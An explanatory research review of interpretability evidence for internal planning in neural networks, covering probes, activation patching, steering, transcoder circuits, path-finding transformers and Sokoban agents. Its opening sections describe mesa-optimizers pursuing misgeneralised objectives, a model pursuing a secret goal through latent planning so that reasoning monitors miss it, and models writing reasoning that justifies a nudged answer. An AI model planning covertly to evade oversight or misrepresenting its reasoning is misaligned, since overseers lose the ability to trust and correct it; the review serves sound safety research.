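# Planning and lookahead inside trained neural networks: the interpretability evidence

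## What internal planning means and how it is tested

Internal planning, also called latent or implicit planning, is computation in a neural network's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) that represents a future action or word and uses it to choose an earlier one. A trained network can play strong chess, solve box-pushing puzzles or finish a rhyming couplet without having been programmed to plan. It may work out what comes next, such as the opponent's reply or the word that must end the line, and choose its present output accordingly. Or it may apply a very large number of learned rules to the present state without representing the future. Training does not show which method the network uses, because it only adjusts the weights until the outputs score well.

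A network that follows enough good rules can make the same moves as one that plans ahead, so good performance does not show that a network plans. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes this point by defining an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Whether a network is an optimiser therefore depends on the algorithm it runs, and finding out requires looking inside the network.

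"Risks from Learned Optimization" describes the risk that training might accidentally produce an optimiser, called a mesa-optimizer, whose objective matches the intended one only on the training data. In one example, an agent earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red, and it may learn to seek red things instead. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it would then navigate skilfully to the wrong place. A network that only applies rules can also fail in new surroundings, but a network that plans could pursue the wrong objective through steps that nobody saw in training.

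Developers can read the reasoning a language model writes before it answers and hope to catch dangerous intentions there. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, warn that a model could work towards a secret goal without alerting such monitors if its planning stays in the activations. Behavioural experiments already hint that written reasoning can follow a conclusion instead of producing it. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, cite experiments in which researchers nudged models towards an incorrect answer and the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. They argue that the answer must have been present in the model before the justification began. This is a fair inference about timing, but it doesn't establish where in the network the answer was represented or how it shaped the text.

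### The parts of a transformer

Much of the evidence comes from transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer processes its input as a sequence of positions. In a language model, each position holds a token, which is a word or part of one. In the chess network of the engine Leela Chess Zero, each of the 64 squares is a position. At every position the network keeps a vector, called the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token or square and then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from one position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at a single position. Both add their output to the residual stream. In the usual design, the vector at any depth is therefore a sum of contributions, and a researcher can replace or delete one of them and leave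 the rest alone. After the last layer, the network converts the vectors into scores, called logits, and converts the logits into probabilities for the next token or move. A single run from input to output is called a forward pass.

A language model runs a forward pass for each token it writes, and its attention heads can use information only from the current position and earlier ones. If the model computes a rhyme word at the end of a poem's first line, that position can store the word for every later position to use. A planning site is a token position and layer where changing the stored information changes the goal word, such as the rhyme, that the model later writes.

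The fixed number of layers is also a reason to expect little planning. Kambhampati and colleagues, whom Maar and colleagues quote, argue that a system that spends constant time on each token cannot be doing principled reasoning by itself. Maar and colleagues reply that people are generally poor planners but still prepare words ahead when they speak, so a limited kind of planning remains plausible. The objection still has some force, because any planning within a single pass has to fit into the available layers.

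### Heuristics, lookahead and search

A heuristic is a rule that picks an action from features of the present state without working out what follows. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. A network could learn to play forks from how they look on the board, and often do well, without representing the capture that comes next. Earlier studies cited in the paper give some reason to expect this, because they suggest that networks with a residual stream tend to add up the results of many shallow circuits.

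Lookahead means using a representation of later moves to choose the present move, along at least one line of play. Search is lookahead that compares several possible lines and picks among them. Search is the harder of the two to demonstrate. For lookahead, an experimenter has to find one represented continuation and show that the present move depends on it; for search, at least two continuations and some sign that the choice between them decides the move. Jenner and colleagues claim only lookahead for their chess network. That matters for the safety argument, since an optimiser in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues searches by definition, and a network that follows a single line would not yet qualify. (They were themselves unsure, in a footnote, whether search is either necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.)

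Planning depth, or the horizon, is how far ahead the represented future is, counted in steps. In chess a step is a move, which in this report always means one turn by one player. Researchers usually check the represented moves against the principal variation, the best line of play for both sides from a given position.

In a language model, forward planning means forming an early internal representation of a goal word that causes the word to appear later. Backward planning means that the same representation also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to the goal, as when a model that is going to write *accountant* writes *an* before it. Hanna and Ameisen require both for planning, meaning that the representation must cause the goal word at least two tokens later and also cause a context that "licenses" that word. Maar and colleagues define forward planning more loosely, as forming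 an early representation that encodes properties of the goal, and require causal effects only for what they call successful planning. Two papers can therefore report forward planning on quite different amounts of evidence, so it is useful to check whether the claim is supported by an intervention.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a given fact from a network's activations. Researchers run the network on many inputs, save the residual stream at one layer and position, and label each saved vector with the fact, such as the word the model wrote later. A linear probe then computes softmax(*W***h** + **b**), where **h** is the saved vector, *W* and **b** are the numbers the probe learns, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. If the probe predicts well on inputs outside its training set, the fact can be recovered from **h**.

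A probe can score well by learning the task itself rather than by reading information already in the representation. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word type a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict the labels. No representation could contain these labels, so any success on this control task comes from the probe's own learning. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scored 90% on the real task and 85% on the control would have a selectivity of only 5 points, so its 90% would be weak evidence that the representation contains the information. On part-of-speech tagging, they found linear probes more selective than MLP probes at similar accuracy.

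*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to this criterion, arguing that memorisation is part of knowing a language, as in word learning, and that a weak probe may miss information a representation holds. That seems right if the aim is to find out whether information is present in any form. For claims about planning, though, a simple probe is safer, because a powerful one may compute the future move or word itself from information about the present. To check for this, Jenner and colleagues also trained their probe on a copy of the network with random weights, which had learned nothing about chess.

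The deeper weakness of probing is that a network may carry information it does not use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), trained models on tasks that did or did not require a linguistic property such as the tense of a verb. Probes recovered the property about equally well in both cases. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, explain how this could mislead research on planning. If a position late in the prompt attends strongly to an earlier rhyme word, it will pick up information about the rhyme whether or not later computation uses it. They therefore distinguish a planning-compatible representation, from which a probe can decode the future word unusually well, from a causally active planning site, where replacing the activation redirects what the model writes.

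### Patching and ablation

Activation patching replaces one activation with its value from a run on a different input, to see how much the output depends on it. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites, say, the output of one MLP with the saved value. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that MLP output carries information about the landmark. Repeating this for every layer and position shows where the information is at each stage.

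The choice of the second input determines what the experiment can find. If the second input were an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt, the same procedure would locate where the network represents the sentence's language rather than the landmark. For a chess network, the second input is a slightly altered board. To study lookahead, researchers need an alteration that matters to a player who works out the next moves but makes little difference under a simple rule.

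The direction of copying also affects which components the test identifies. Copying activations from the altered run into the normal one tests whether the activations they replace are necessary for the behaviour, while copying from the normal run into the altered one tests whether the copied activations are sufficient to restore it. If, for example, the behaviour depends on component C, and C fires only when A and B both do, breaking either A or B breaks the behaviour, so the test of necessity identifies both. Repairing only one doesn't bring the behaviour back while the other remains broken, so the test of sufficiency misses both. If C needs only one of the two, the test of sufficiency identifies both and the test of necessity misses them.

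Ablation, a blunter method, sets a component or activation to zero or, in a milder variant, to its average over many inputs, and measures the change in output. Zero is an arbitrary value, and ablating a component removes everything it carried, so the output may suffer for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. A small effect is also weak evidence that a component is unused, because some networks have backup heads that take over when another head is ablated. Heimersheim and Nanda report a case in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss.

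Patching an early component changes everything downstream of it, so it is hard to tell which route the effect took. Path patching narrows the intervention to the connection between two chosen components. It can show, for example, whether a head influences the output directly or only through a later head.

Researchers often report the size of these effects in log odds. If the network gives an output the probability *p*, its log odds are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 0 when *p* is 50%. Reducing the log odds from 0 by 1.0 gives odds of *e*⁻¹, or about 0.37 to 1, and a probability of 0.37/1.37, or about 27%. A reduction of 0.5 would instead leave about 38%, and a reduction of 2.0 about 12%. The probability changes much less if it starts at 99%, where a reduction of 1.0 only lowers it to about 97%. A large effect in log odds therefore shows that the network relied on the component, but the network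 may still choose the same move or word.

### Steering, and the trouble with unnatural states

Steering adds a vector to the activations to push the network towards a chosen output. Maar and colleagues build the vector by taking the mean activation at a certain position in lines that rhyme with *pain* and subtracting the mean at the same position in lines that rhyme with *sick*. They multiply the difference by 1.5 and add it to the residual stream at a single token. If the poem's next line then ends in an *-ain* rhyme, the activation at that token can control the rhyme. Because the model writes the words leading up to the rhyme itself, researchers can also check whether those words changed to suit the new ending.

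Steering directly shows that a network responds when its activations are changed. To show that the network uses the same route without intervention, the altered state must resemble one the network could reach by itself, and often it does not. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily an intervention can move activations outside their natural range. Suppose that all activations for some class of inputs lie within a disc of radius *r*. Combining the horizontal coordinate of an activation at the disc's rightmost edge with the vertical coordinate of one at its top gives a point *r*√2 from the centre, outside the disc, although both original activations were ordinary. They also measured such departures in three common intervention methods, and noted that Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic multiplied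 some feature values by up to 15.

Departures of this kind can be harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part. They can also activate pathways that are inactive on ordinary inputs and happen to produce the expected answer, in which case the experiment appears to confirm a mechanism that the network never uses. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied how to detect this problem. In four language models, they planted pathways that stayed inactive on every test prompt, so they knew which interventions had succeeded through those pathways. Common measures of how far the altered activation lay from natural ones were not useful for detecting these cases, and two of the measures did worse than chance on a pronoun task.

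Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful interventions in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models relied on unusual downstream activity, which is somewhat reassuring. In the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on a grammar task, but this was for an optimised intervention that they had deliberately barred from using the directions that carry the genuine signal. Their test also works poorly when each unit stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual. Modest patches between natural inputs probably deserve more trust than large multiples of a vector, and a finding that holds under several kinds of intervention deserves more trust than one based on either alone.

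### Transcoder feature circuits

Probes and patches test for something the researcher already has in mind, while feature circuits are meant to show the intermediate steps as well. Feature circuits use transcoders, auxiliary models that approximate a layer's computation with a sparse set of features, each meant to stand for one concept. A transcoder takes the input **h** of an MLP, computes a long vector **z** = *f*(*W*ₑₙ꜀**h** + **b**ₑₙ꜀) whose entries are the features, and reconstructs the MLP's output as *W*𝒹ₑ꜀**z** + **b**𝒹ₑ꜀. Here *f* is a simple nonlinear function, and training sets the weights. Training also forces almost all entries of **z** to be zero on any given input. The transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen used for the Qwen-3 language models have 163,840 features per layer. People label the features by hand, based on the texts that activate them most and the tokens they make more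 likely.

To trace one output, the researcher replaces every MLP with its transcoder plus an error term for the difference between their outputs, and freezes the attention patterns and the scaling factors that normalise the residual stream. Every remaining influence between features is then linear, so its size can be calculated exactly. The result is a feature circuit, a graph of which features activate which others on the way to the output. Anthropic calls it an attribution graph. A planned word, if there is one, should appear as a feature upstream of the word the model is about to write.

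Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what a head copied but not why it attended to that position, which may be half of the explanation when a model has to find the word it should rhyme with. The error terms represent computation that has no label. A missing feature may reflect a gap in the transcoder rather than in the network, and a label such as "accountant" is a human judgement about a handful of texts. Hanna and Ameisen therefore also switch features off or amplify them and observe the output, which brings back the difficulties of intervention. Computing requirements also limit the method. Maar and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder, the more elaborate kind that Lindsey and colleagues used, takes days on an expensive graphics processor even for a model of modest size.

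### Why decodable information is not a plan

Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Its output is very predictable, and a probe could probably read many of its future tokens from its present activations. Yet the task requires no planning, because each number follows from the one before and no later number has to influence an earlier one.

The other example is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A language model may already represent *Austin* when it has read only as far as *Texas*, and removing that representation may stop it from writing *Austin* later. In that case the early representation is decodable and also causes the later word. But the model must first write *is*, which it can predict without representing *Austin*. If the representation of *Austin* did not help to produce *is*, there was no backward planning, and so by their definition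 no plan, because the model only retrieved the answer early and kept it until it was needed.

Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether models use the information they encode. They gave Llama-3 8B and several Qwen-3 models the first sentence of a simple story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. At the last token of the prompt, before Llama-3 8B had written anything, a probe predicted which of four common animals would appear with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 (a measure that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect). Dong and colleagues had treated similar probe results as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced all activations at that token, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested this way, the story switched to the other prompt's animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and in most cases the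 animal did not change.

The sentences the models wrote supported the same conclusion. One model wrote of "a small, curious fox", and the words before *fox* would suit many animals. The patching result alone is not decisive, because the story's opening sentence was still available at all the other positions and the model may have arrived at the same animal again from there. But in that case the model did not need the information at the last token, which the probe's success did not show.

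### Senses in which planning could be graded

One network can plan more than another in several senses. It may plan further ahead, representing a word or move ten steps away rather than two. Its plans may have a stronger causal effect on its output, which researchers measure in log odds or as the share of outputs that an intervention redirects. It may also plan on a larger share of its inputs; Jenner and colleagues, for instance, studied difficult chess puzzles and do not claim that their network looks ahead in every position. Finally, its planning mechanism may be more complete. With a less complete mechanism, a language model may represent a goal word that later appears without that representation affecting the words leading up to it, and a chess network may follow one line of play without comparing it with another.

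## Path-finding in small transformers

The learned planning algorithm that researchers understand in most detail is one that a small transformer uses to find paths through trees. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained the model on trees of 16 nodes. Each tree starts from a root, every other node has exactly one parent, and no node has more than two children. A node without children is a leaf.

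The prompt lists the tree's 15 edges, then a goal, which is always a leaf, and then the root. The network has to write the path from the root to the goal, one node per forward pass. Forks make this hard. If the root has two children, nothing near the root shows which one leads to the goal, so the network has to work that out before it writes the first step.

The network has 1.2 million parameters and six layers, each with one attention head. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. More than 10¹⁹ such trees exist, so it can't have memorised the answers.

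### Backward chaining, layer by layer

The network learned to work up the tree from the goal, which Brinkmann and colleagues call backward chaining. Each node has only one parent, so working upward involves no choices, whereas working down from the root means choosing a branch at every fork.

Suppose a small tree has the edges A→B, A→C, B→D, B→E, C→F, F→G, F→H and H→K, with A as the root and K as the goal. Each edge takes up two tokens, one for the parent and one for the child. In the first layer, the attention head copies the parent into the child's position, so the position of K in the edge list holds the whole edge H→K. A linear probe for the edge at the child's position had an F1 score of 0.11 before this layer and 1.00 after it. The same head also copies the goal into the last position of the prompt, where the network will produce its answer.

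From the second layer on, the head at the last position attends to the edge whose child matches the node it has just reached and copies that edge's parent. Brinkmann and colleagues call this a deduction head.

| Layer | Copied to the last position | Path held there afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | K, the goal | K |
| 2 | H, from the edge H→K | H→K |
| 3 | F, from the edge F→H | F→H→K |
| 4 | C, from the edge C→F | C→F→H→K |
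| 5 | A, from the edge A→C | A→C→F→H→K |
| 6 | nothing further, because the path has reached the root | A→C→F→H→K |

The network then outputs C, the node after A. It runs again with C as the current node, and now three climbs are enough. The first layer only prepares the edges, so a network with *L* layers can climb at most *L* − 1 edges this way, or five in this case.

This is lookahead but not search, since the climb follows a single line without comparing C with B. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) makes a similar criticism of theoretical work, noting that most proofs that transformers can learn path-finding concern trees, where little real search is needed because at most one path joins two nodes.

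### When the path is longer than the layers

One of the trees shown by Brinkmann and colleagues consists of two chains leaving the root, node 14. The first is 14→11→1→3→0→4→2→7→15→13 and the second is 14→10→5→12→9→8→6. Node 13 is nine edges from the root. If it is the goal, climbing five edges from it reaches only node 0, which isn't enough to determine whether the path starts with 11 or 10.

The network gets further by chaining at other positions in parallel. It uses tokens whose content it no longer needs, which Brinkmann and colleagues call register tokens. These include commas and parent tokens whose content the first layer has already copied elsewhere. At each register token, the network selects a node in the first layer and climbs the tree from there. Which node it selects depends mainly on the token's position. Position 36, for instance, usually starts from node 6, unless node 6 is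 a leaf or hasn't yet appeared in the list. The register tokens come before the goal in the prompt and cannot attend to it, so the network builds these partial paths without information about which ones it will need.

Suppose one register starts from node 2 and another from node 3. After four layers, every position has climbed three edges. The last position holds 2→7→15→13, the first register holds 3→0→4→2, and the second holds 14→11→1→3. In the last two layers, the head at the last position can attach the first register's piece at node 2 and then the second's at node 3. The joined path covers all nine edges, and the network can output 11. With less convenient starting nodes, the pieces would leave a gap.

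In such cases the network falls back on the heads in layers 5 and 6. These heads attend to every edge except those leaving the current node, and each edge they attend to lowers the score of its child and raises the score of its parent. A leaf's score is therefore only lowered, while a node in the middle of the tree has its score raised and lowered by about the same amount. Because the heads skip the edges leading to the current node's children, those children's scores are not lowered, and the scores of those with children of their own rise.

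Brinkmann and colleagues call this one-step lookahead, but it is close to a heuristic, since it favours children that are not leaves without checking whether the goal lies below them. It works best on long paths, because a long path in a 16-node tree leaves few nodes for side branches. Some of the model's 99.7% accuracy may therefore come from a rule that does not work out the path to the goal. In the tree with two chains, though, the rule would not help at the root, where both children have children of their own.

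### The causal tests

To test the backward-chaining account, Brinkmann and colleagues used causal scrubbing, a form of patching in which the hypothesis says which activations should be interchangeable. If they are right, the head in layer *ℓ* writes the node that lies *ℓ* − 1 edges above the goal. Swapping its output for the output on a different tree with the same node in that place should then do no harm. They scored each swap as

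(*L*ₛ − *L*ᵣ) / (*L*ₘ − *L*ᵣ),

where *L*ₛ is the network's test loss (its average error) after the swap, *L*ₘ its normal loss and *L*ᵣ the loss of a model that guesses uniformly. A score of 1 means that the swap changed nothing.

For paths of up to five edges, the score was close to 1 for every head. On longer paths the first four heads still passed, but swapping the outputs of the last two made the network give wrong answers with high confidence, as one would expect if those heads were merging paths or applying the fallback. A head that did nothing would also pass this test, but attention is the only way for information to move between positions, and with one head per layer it has few other routes.

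Brinkmann and colleagues trained a probe to read the partial paths from the registers after layer 4, and it reached an F1 score of about 0.93. They then replaced the register activations with those from other trees, at forks where the network had to choose. This had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, almost none at five and a large effect beyond that. This is strong evidence that the network uses the registers, because the damage began at about the distance where the chain from the goal runs out of layers. The effect did not account for every long-path prediction, and the fallback probably explains part of the rest. When they repeated the scrubbing but left the register and fallback contributions in place, they recovered most of the network's performance across all path lengths.

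However, this account covers only part of the network's behaviour. The network was trained on shuffled edge lists, but the analysis covers only lists that run from the leaves up to the root. According to the team's summary, *Finding backward chaining circuits in transformers*, the network chains backwards from all 15 child positions when the list runs from the root down to the leaves. The team also spent most of its time on one network. It trained others, with four heads per layer, to find paths in general directed graphs, but had trouble interpreting them by hand.

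### Merging sets of reachable nodes

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) studies directed acyclic graphs. A node in these graphs can have several parents, so a search can branch even when it works backward from the goal. The network receives the edges, a start node and a goal node, and has to output the next node on a path from the start to the goal. It has six layers with one attention head each and no causal mask, so every position can attend to every other.

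A network trained on ordinary random graphs, which seldom require looking more than one or two steps ahead, had low accuracy on problems that required five. Saparov and colleagues therefore built a balanced set, with graphs of up to 41 nodes, that ruled out simple shortcuts and spread the required lookahead evenly from 1 to 20 steps. A network trained on 883 million of these examples was nearly perfect on every test set.

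In the proposed algorithm, each node's position stores a set of nodes, either those the node can reach or those that can reach it. In each layer, attention copies the set stored for a node at the boundary of the current set, and the position stores the union of the two. Consider a chain of nodes numbered 1 to 9 in which each position collects the nodes that lead to it. After the first layer, position 9 holds {8, 9}. In the second layer it copies {7, 8} from position 8, which extends its set back to 7. In the third it copies from position 7, whose set already extends back to 5, and in the fourth it copies from position 5, whose set extends back to 1. Position 9's reach doubles with each layer, from 1 step to 2, 4 and 8, because the other positions extend their own sets at the same time.

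Saparov and colleagues observed this pattern in one of their networks. On 100 graphs that required nine steps, nodes on the path copied information mostly from the node one step back in layers 1 and 2, two steps back in layer 3 and four steps back in layer 4. A second network seemed to work backwards in some layers and forwards in others.

To trace the algorithm, the researchers changed individual attention weights, recorded which changes lowered the score of the network's answer, and patched the input to find what information each important attention step relied on. They found the merging algorithm on almost all examples in the trained networks, but not in an untrained one. However, they counted the algorithm as present if an unbroken series of merges linked the output to every node on the correct path. This is good evidence about the correct path, but weaker evidence that the network searches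 by also building sets along the wrong branches and comparing them to choose. They also acknowledge that the network may use other algorithms or heuristics at the same time.

### How far the number of layers limits planning

Attention in one layer can only read what earlier layers have written, so a chain of lookups in which each depends on the previous result cannot be longer than the number of layers. This limit is the valid part of the objection that a fixed amount of computation per token rules out planning. But a network can find a path much longer than its number of layers if it works out pieces of the path in parallel.

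Later theoretical work found that the range can triple with each layer, rather than double. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that decide whether a path connects each pair of nodes. It proves that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can do this perfectly when no two connected nodes are more than 3ᴸ steps apart, and that with non-negative weights it fails on some graph with a distance of 3ᴸ + 1. If each position's set covers *r* steps, two positions up to 2*r* steps apart can recognise that their sets overlap, and copying the other's set adds another *r*, which extends the range to 3*r*. Trained versions with two and three layers were reliable up to about 9 and 27 steps respectively, and an ordinary two-layer transformer had the same limit as its simplified counterpart.

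| Growth of reach | 3 layers | 6 layers | 12 layers | Layers for a path of 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step per layer, *L* − 1 (Brinkmann and colleagues, without registers) | 2 | 5 | 11 | 1,001 |
| Doubling, 2ᴸ⁻¹ (Saparov and colleagues) | 4 | 32 | 2,048 | 11 |
| Tripling, 3ᴸ (Ye and colleagues) | 27 | 729 | 531,441 | 7 |

The numbers for doubling and tripling are upper limits. Saparov and colleagues found that their networks often merged smaller sets than they could have, which makes sense because the networks had more layers than the task required. The order of the input can also keep a network below these limits. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) derives that some longer chains can be solved only if the facts appear in a suitable order. In its experiments, a three-layer model's accuracy was 100% on three-step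 problems, 46.1% on four-step problems and 25.1% on five-step problems.

How much a network can do in parallel also depends on the task. An edge list fixes every connection in advance, so a network can work out the end of a path before the beginning. In chess, the available replies depend on earlier moves, so it is less clear how a network could work out the end of a line separately.

All these limits apply to a single forward pass. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) shows that a one-layer transformer can find the path between a tree's goal node and its root if it writes out each step, because each pass then has to find only one node's parent. Recurrent networks, such as those that play Sokoban, can gain depth by running extra passes before they act.

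### Where training fails

A network may have enough layers for an algorithm and still not learn it. Saparov and colleagues trained an eight-layer network of fixed size from 14 random starting points for each graph size. As the graphs grew, the share of runs that learned the task fell almost to zero. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger networks did not reliably need less training to learn the task. Letting the network write out its search didn't remove the difficulty either. In one version, the network alternated between selecting a visited node and naming an unvisited child of that node. On large graphs, it selected nodes well but named children poorly.

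They concluded that scale alone would probably not produce robust search, though they did not rule out that much larger models or a better curriculum might. This was quite a long extrapolation from their tiny networks.

To explain some failures, Ye and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on random graphs of 20 nodes. It was almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind, but its accuracy dropped to nearly zero on graphs made of two separate ten-node chains, even though connected nodes were at most nine steps apart, which is within the range of two layers. The network had learned to predict a connection when both nodes had many edges. They trace this rule to training graphs with distances beyond the network's range. The correct algorithm can't solve those graphs in two layers, but the rule often guesses them correctly. When they removed such graphs from training, the network handled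 the chains.

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) is the most direct test of larger models. It used star graphs, in which several branches of equal length leave a central start node and the model must name the first node on the branch that ends in the goal. Each training run used a single depth and rewarded only the final answer, so a model couldn't learn short problems first and build on them. A small eight-layer transformer discovered a method for three steps of planning but not for four, and adding layers did not help. The large language models GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five after further training on the task. GPT-5.4 reached seven with only solved examples in the prompt and its written reasoning switched off. The criterion was generous, since a depth counted if a model did detectably better than chance for at least one number of branches.

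Models trained on five-step problems could then solve some eight-step problems, although training directly on eight steps had taught them nothing. Xu and colleagues use this result to explain why Saparov and colleagues' networks could plan much deeper than their own. Those networks were trained on a balanced mix of easy and hard problems, and each additional step requires only one more round of the same computation. On this view, the models are limited by the difficulty of discovering the method rather than of carrying it out. When Xu and colleagues taught models to write out the walk back from the goal, the models solved 20-step problems after only 20 training updates. This is a far more encouraging result than Saparov and colleagues got with written search, but star graphs are easier to search because they fork only at the centre.

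### From path-finding to larger networks

These networks show that ordinary next-token training can produce lookahead, and researchers can look for their specific components in other models. Some of these components resemble ones in language models. The head that joins the two ends of an edge is similar to heads that copy the previous token, and a deduction head is roughly an induction head (one that continues a repeated pattern) run in reverse. In Xu and colleagues' small transformer, attention also concentrated on the path from the goal back to the start, at least when there were three or more branches. They did not intervene on this attention, so the pattern only suggests backward chaining.

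Small transformers can also learn a different algorithm for the same kind of task. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer networks to write shortest paths in graphs of up to ten nodes, with 99.42% accuracy. They found no evidence of step-by-step chaining. The first layer seems to place each edge in a space where nearby edges in the graph lie close together, and the second attends to the edges that contain the current node and the target. They also wrote a program on this principle that always takes the edge that looks closest to the target, and it was right 99.32% of the time. This shows that a system can find nearly all shortest paths in small graphs without representing the nodes in between, although the similar score doesn't prove that the network works the same way.

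Register tokens also bear on the hope that a model with limited depth must write its plans down. *Finding backward chaining circuits in transformers* points out that a language model might use such positions as a hidden scratchpad, preparing several partial plans in parallel and merging them in its last layers. Whether any language model does this is a separate question. A network trained only on path-finding can devote nearly all of its layers to one repeated step, but in a more general model other tasks would compete for those layers, as a commenter on the post noted. A language model would also need layers to extract the edges from ordinary text before it could chain through them.

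## Plans in agents that play Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player moves around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can leave a box stuck in a corner and make the level unsolvable. Good play therefore depends on knowing where a box will go before pushing it.

The path-finding transformers had a fixed number of layers to compute each answer. The main Sokoban agents studied so far are recurrent, meaning they carry their internal state from one move to the next. A plan can keep growing in that state while the agent acts or waits.

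### An agent without a planning module

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked whether an agent could learn to plan without any component designed for planning. Programs such as MuZero learn a model that predicts the results of actions, then run a search procedure on it. A model-free agent is built without either and learns by trial and error which moves lead to reward. The agent received 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and a small penalty for every step.

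The levels are 10×10 grids with four boxes and four targets. The outermost squares are always walls, which leaves an 8×8 playing area. Guez and colleagues sorted the levels by difficulty. The medium set contains levels that a small trained agent failed to solve in ten attempts, and the hard set contains levels that a stronger agent failed to solve in ten attempts.

Their network is called a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, or DRC. Each of its layers has 32 channels, and each channel stores one number for every square of the grid. A layer updates each square using the values at that square and its eight neighbours, and it applies the same weights (called a kernel) everywhere on the board. The best-studied version, DRC(3,3), has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. The papers call each of these internal passes a tick. Each move therefore gets nine layer updates in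 sequence, which build on the state left by earlier moves.

### Signs of planning in the agent's play

Guez and colleagues judged planning by its effects rather than its mechanism. They argued that an agent that plans should cope with unfamiliar layouts, learn from fairly little data and play better when it has more time. DRC(3,3) did well on the first two. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of new levels from the ordinary set, compared with 96% for a large ResNet (a deep convolutional network without recurrence) and 84% for I2A, an agent with a built-in module for simulating the future. After only 20 million steps, it solved 80%, while no other network had passed 25%. When they tested it with seven boxes instead of four, its success rate fell by only 3.5%.

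To test whether extra computing time helps, researchers forced trained agents to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board did not change, but the network kept running its internal passes. The DRC agents then solved about 5% more of the medium levels, while a simpler recurrent network without the grid structure did not improve. This gain is the best behavioural evidence of planning, because a fixed rule that only reads the board would give the same answer each time. The evidence is still indirect, since a recurrent network could use the time to refine something other than a plan, such as an estimate of which squares are dangerous.

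### Reading future moves from each square

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a DRC(3,3) agent that they had trained for 250 million steps. They counted the agent as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

Researchers guessed that a plan in Sokoban would consist of facts about single squares, and tested for two. Box push direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. Agent approach direction is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. Both depend on what the agent does later in the level, so researchers can assign the values only after the level ends.

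For each layer, Bush and colleagues trained a linear probe whose only input was the 32 numbers stored at one square. With five classes, such a probe has just 160 weights, so it has little capacity to compute a plan itself. They compared it with baseline probes that took the board as input instead of the network's state. Because the correct class for most squares is "never", they scored the probes by macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the five classes so that the most common class doesn't dominate.

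The probes on the network's state scored far above the baselines in all three layers. Enlarging the input from one square to a 3×3 patch improved the baselines considerably but the network probes hardly at all, so the network seems to store information about what will happen at each square at that square. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained similar probes on their own DRC(3,3) agent. On hard levels, these probes had F1 scores of 0.86 for box directions and 0.72 for agent directions.

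The baselines were fairly easy to beat, because the right push can depend on a wall six squares away, and a linear probe on a small patch of the board cannot detect that wall. The comparison shows that the network has computed something about the future, but the case that it plans depends more on how this information develops and on what happens when researchers change it.

### How a plan forms and changes

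The directions decoded for each square, drawn as arrows, tend to join into routes from particular boxes to particular targets. The routes often contain mistakes, such as a missing arrow, but the network usually corrects them later. The box routes contain fewer mistakes than the agent's own route. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network first works out where the boxes should go and then how the agent will get to them.

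The researchers decoded the plan after every pass and watched it develop. Some routes grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and several grew at the same time. The researchers therefore compared the process to parallel bidirectional search, a standard method in which a program searches from the start and the goal at once until the two searches meet. This usually takes less work than searching from one end, because each search covers only part of the distance.

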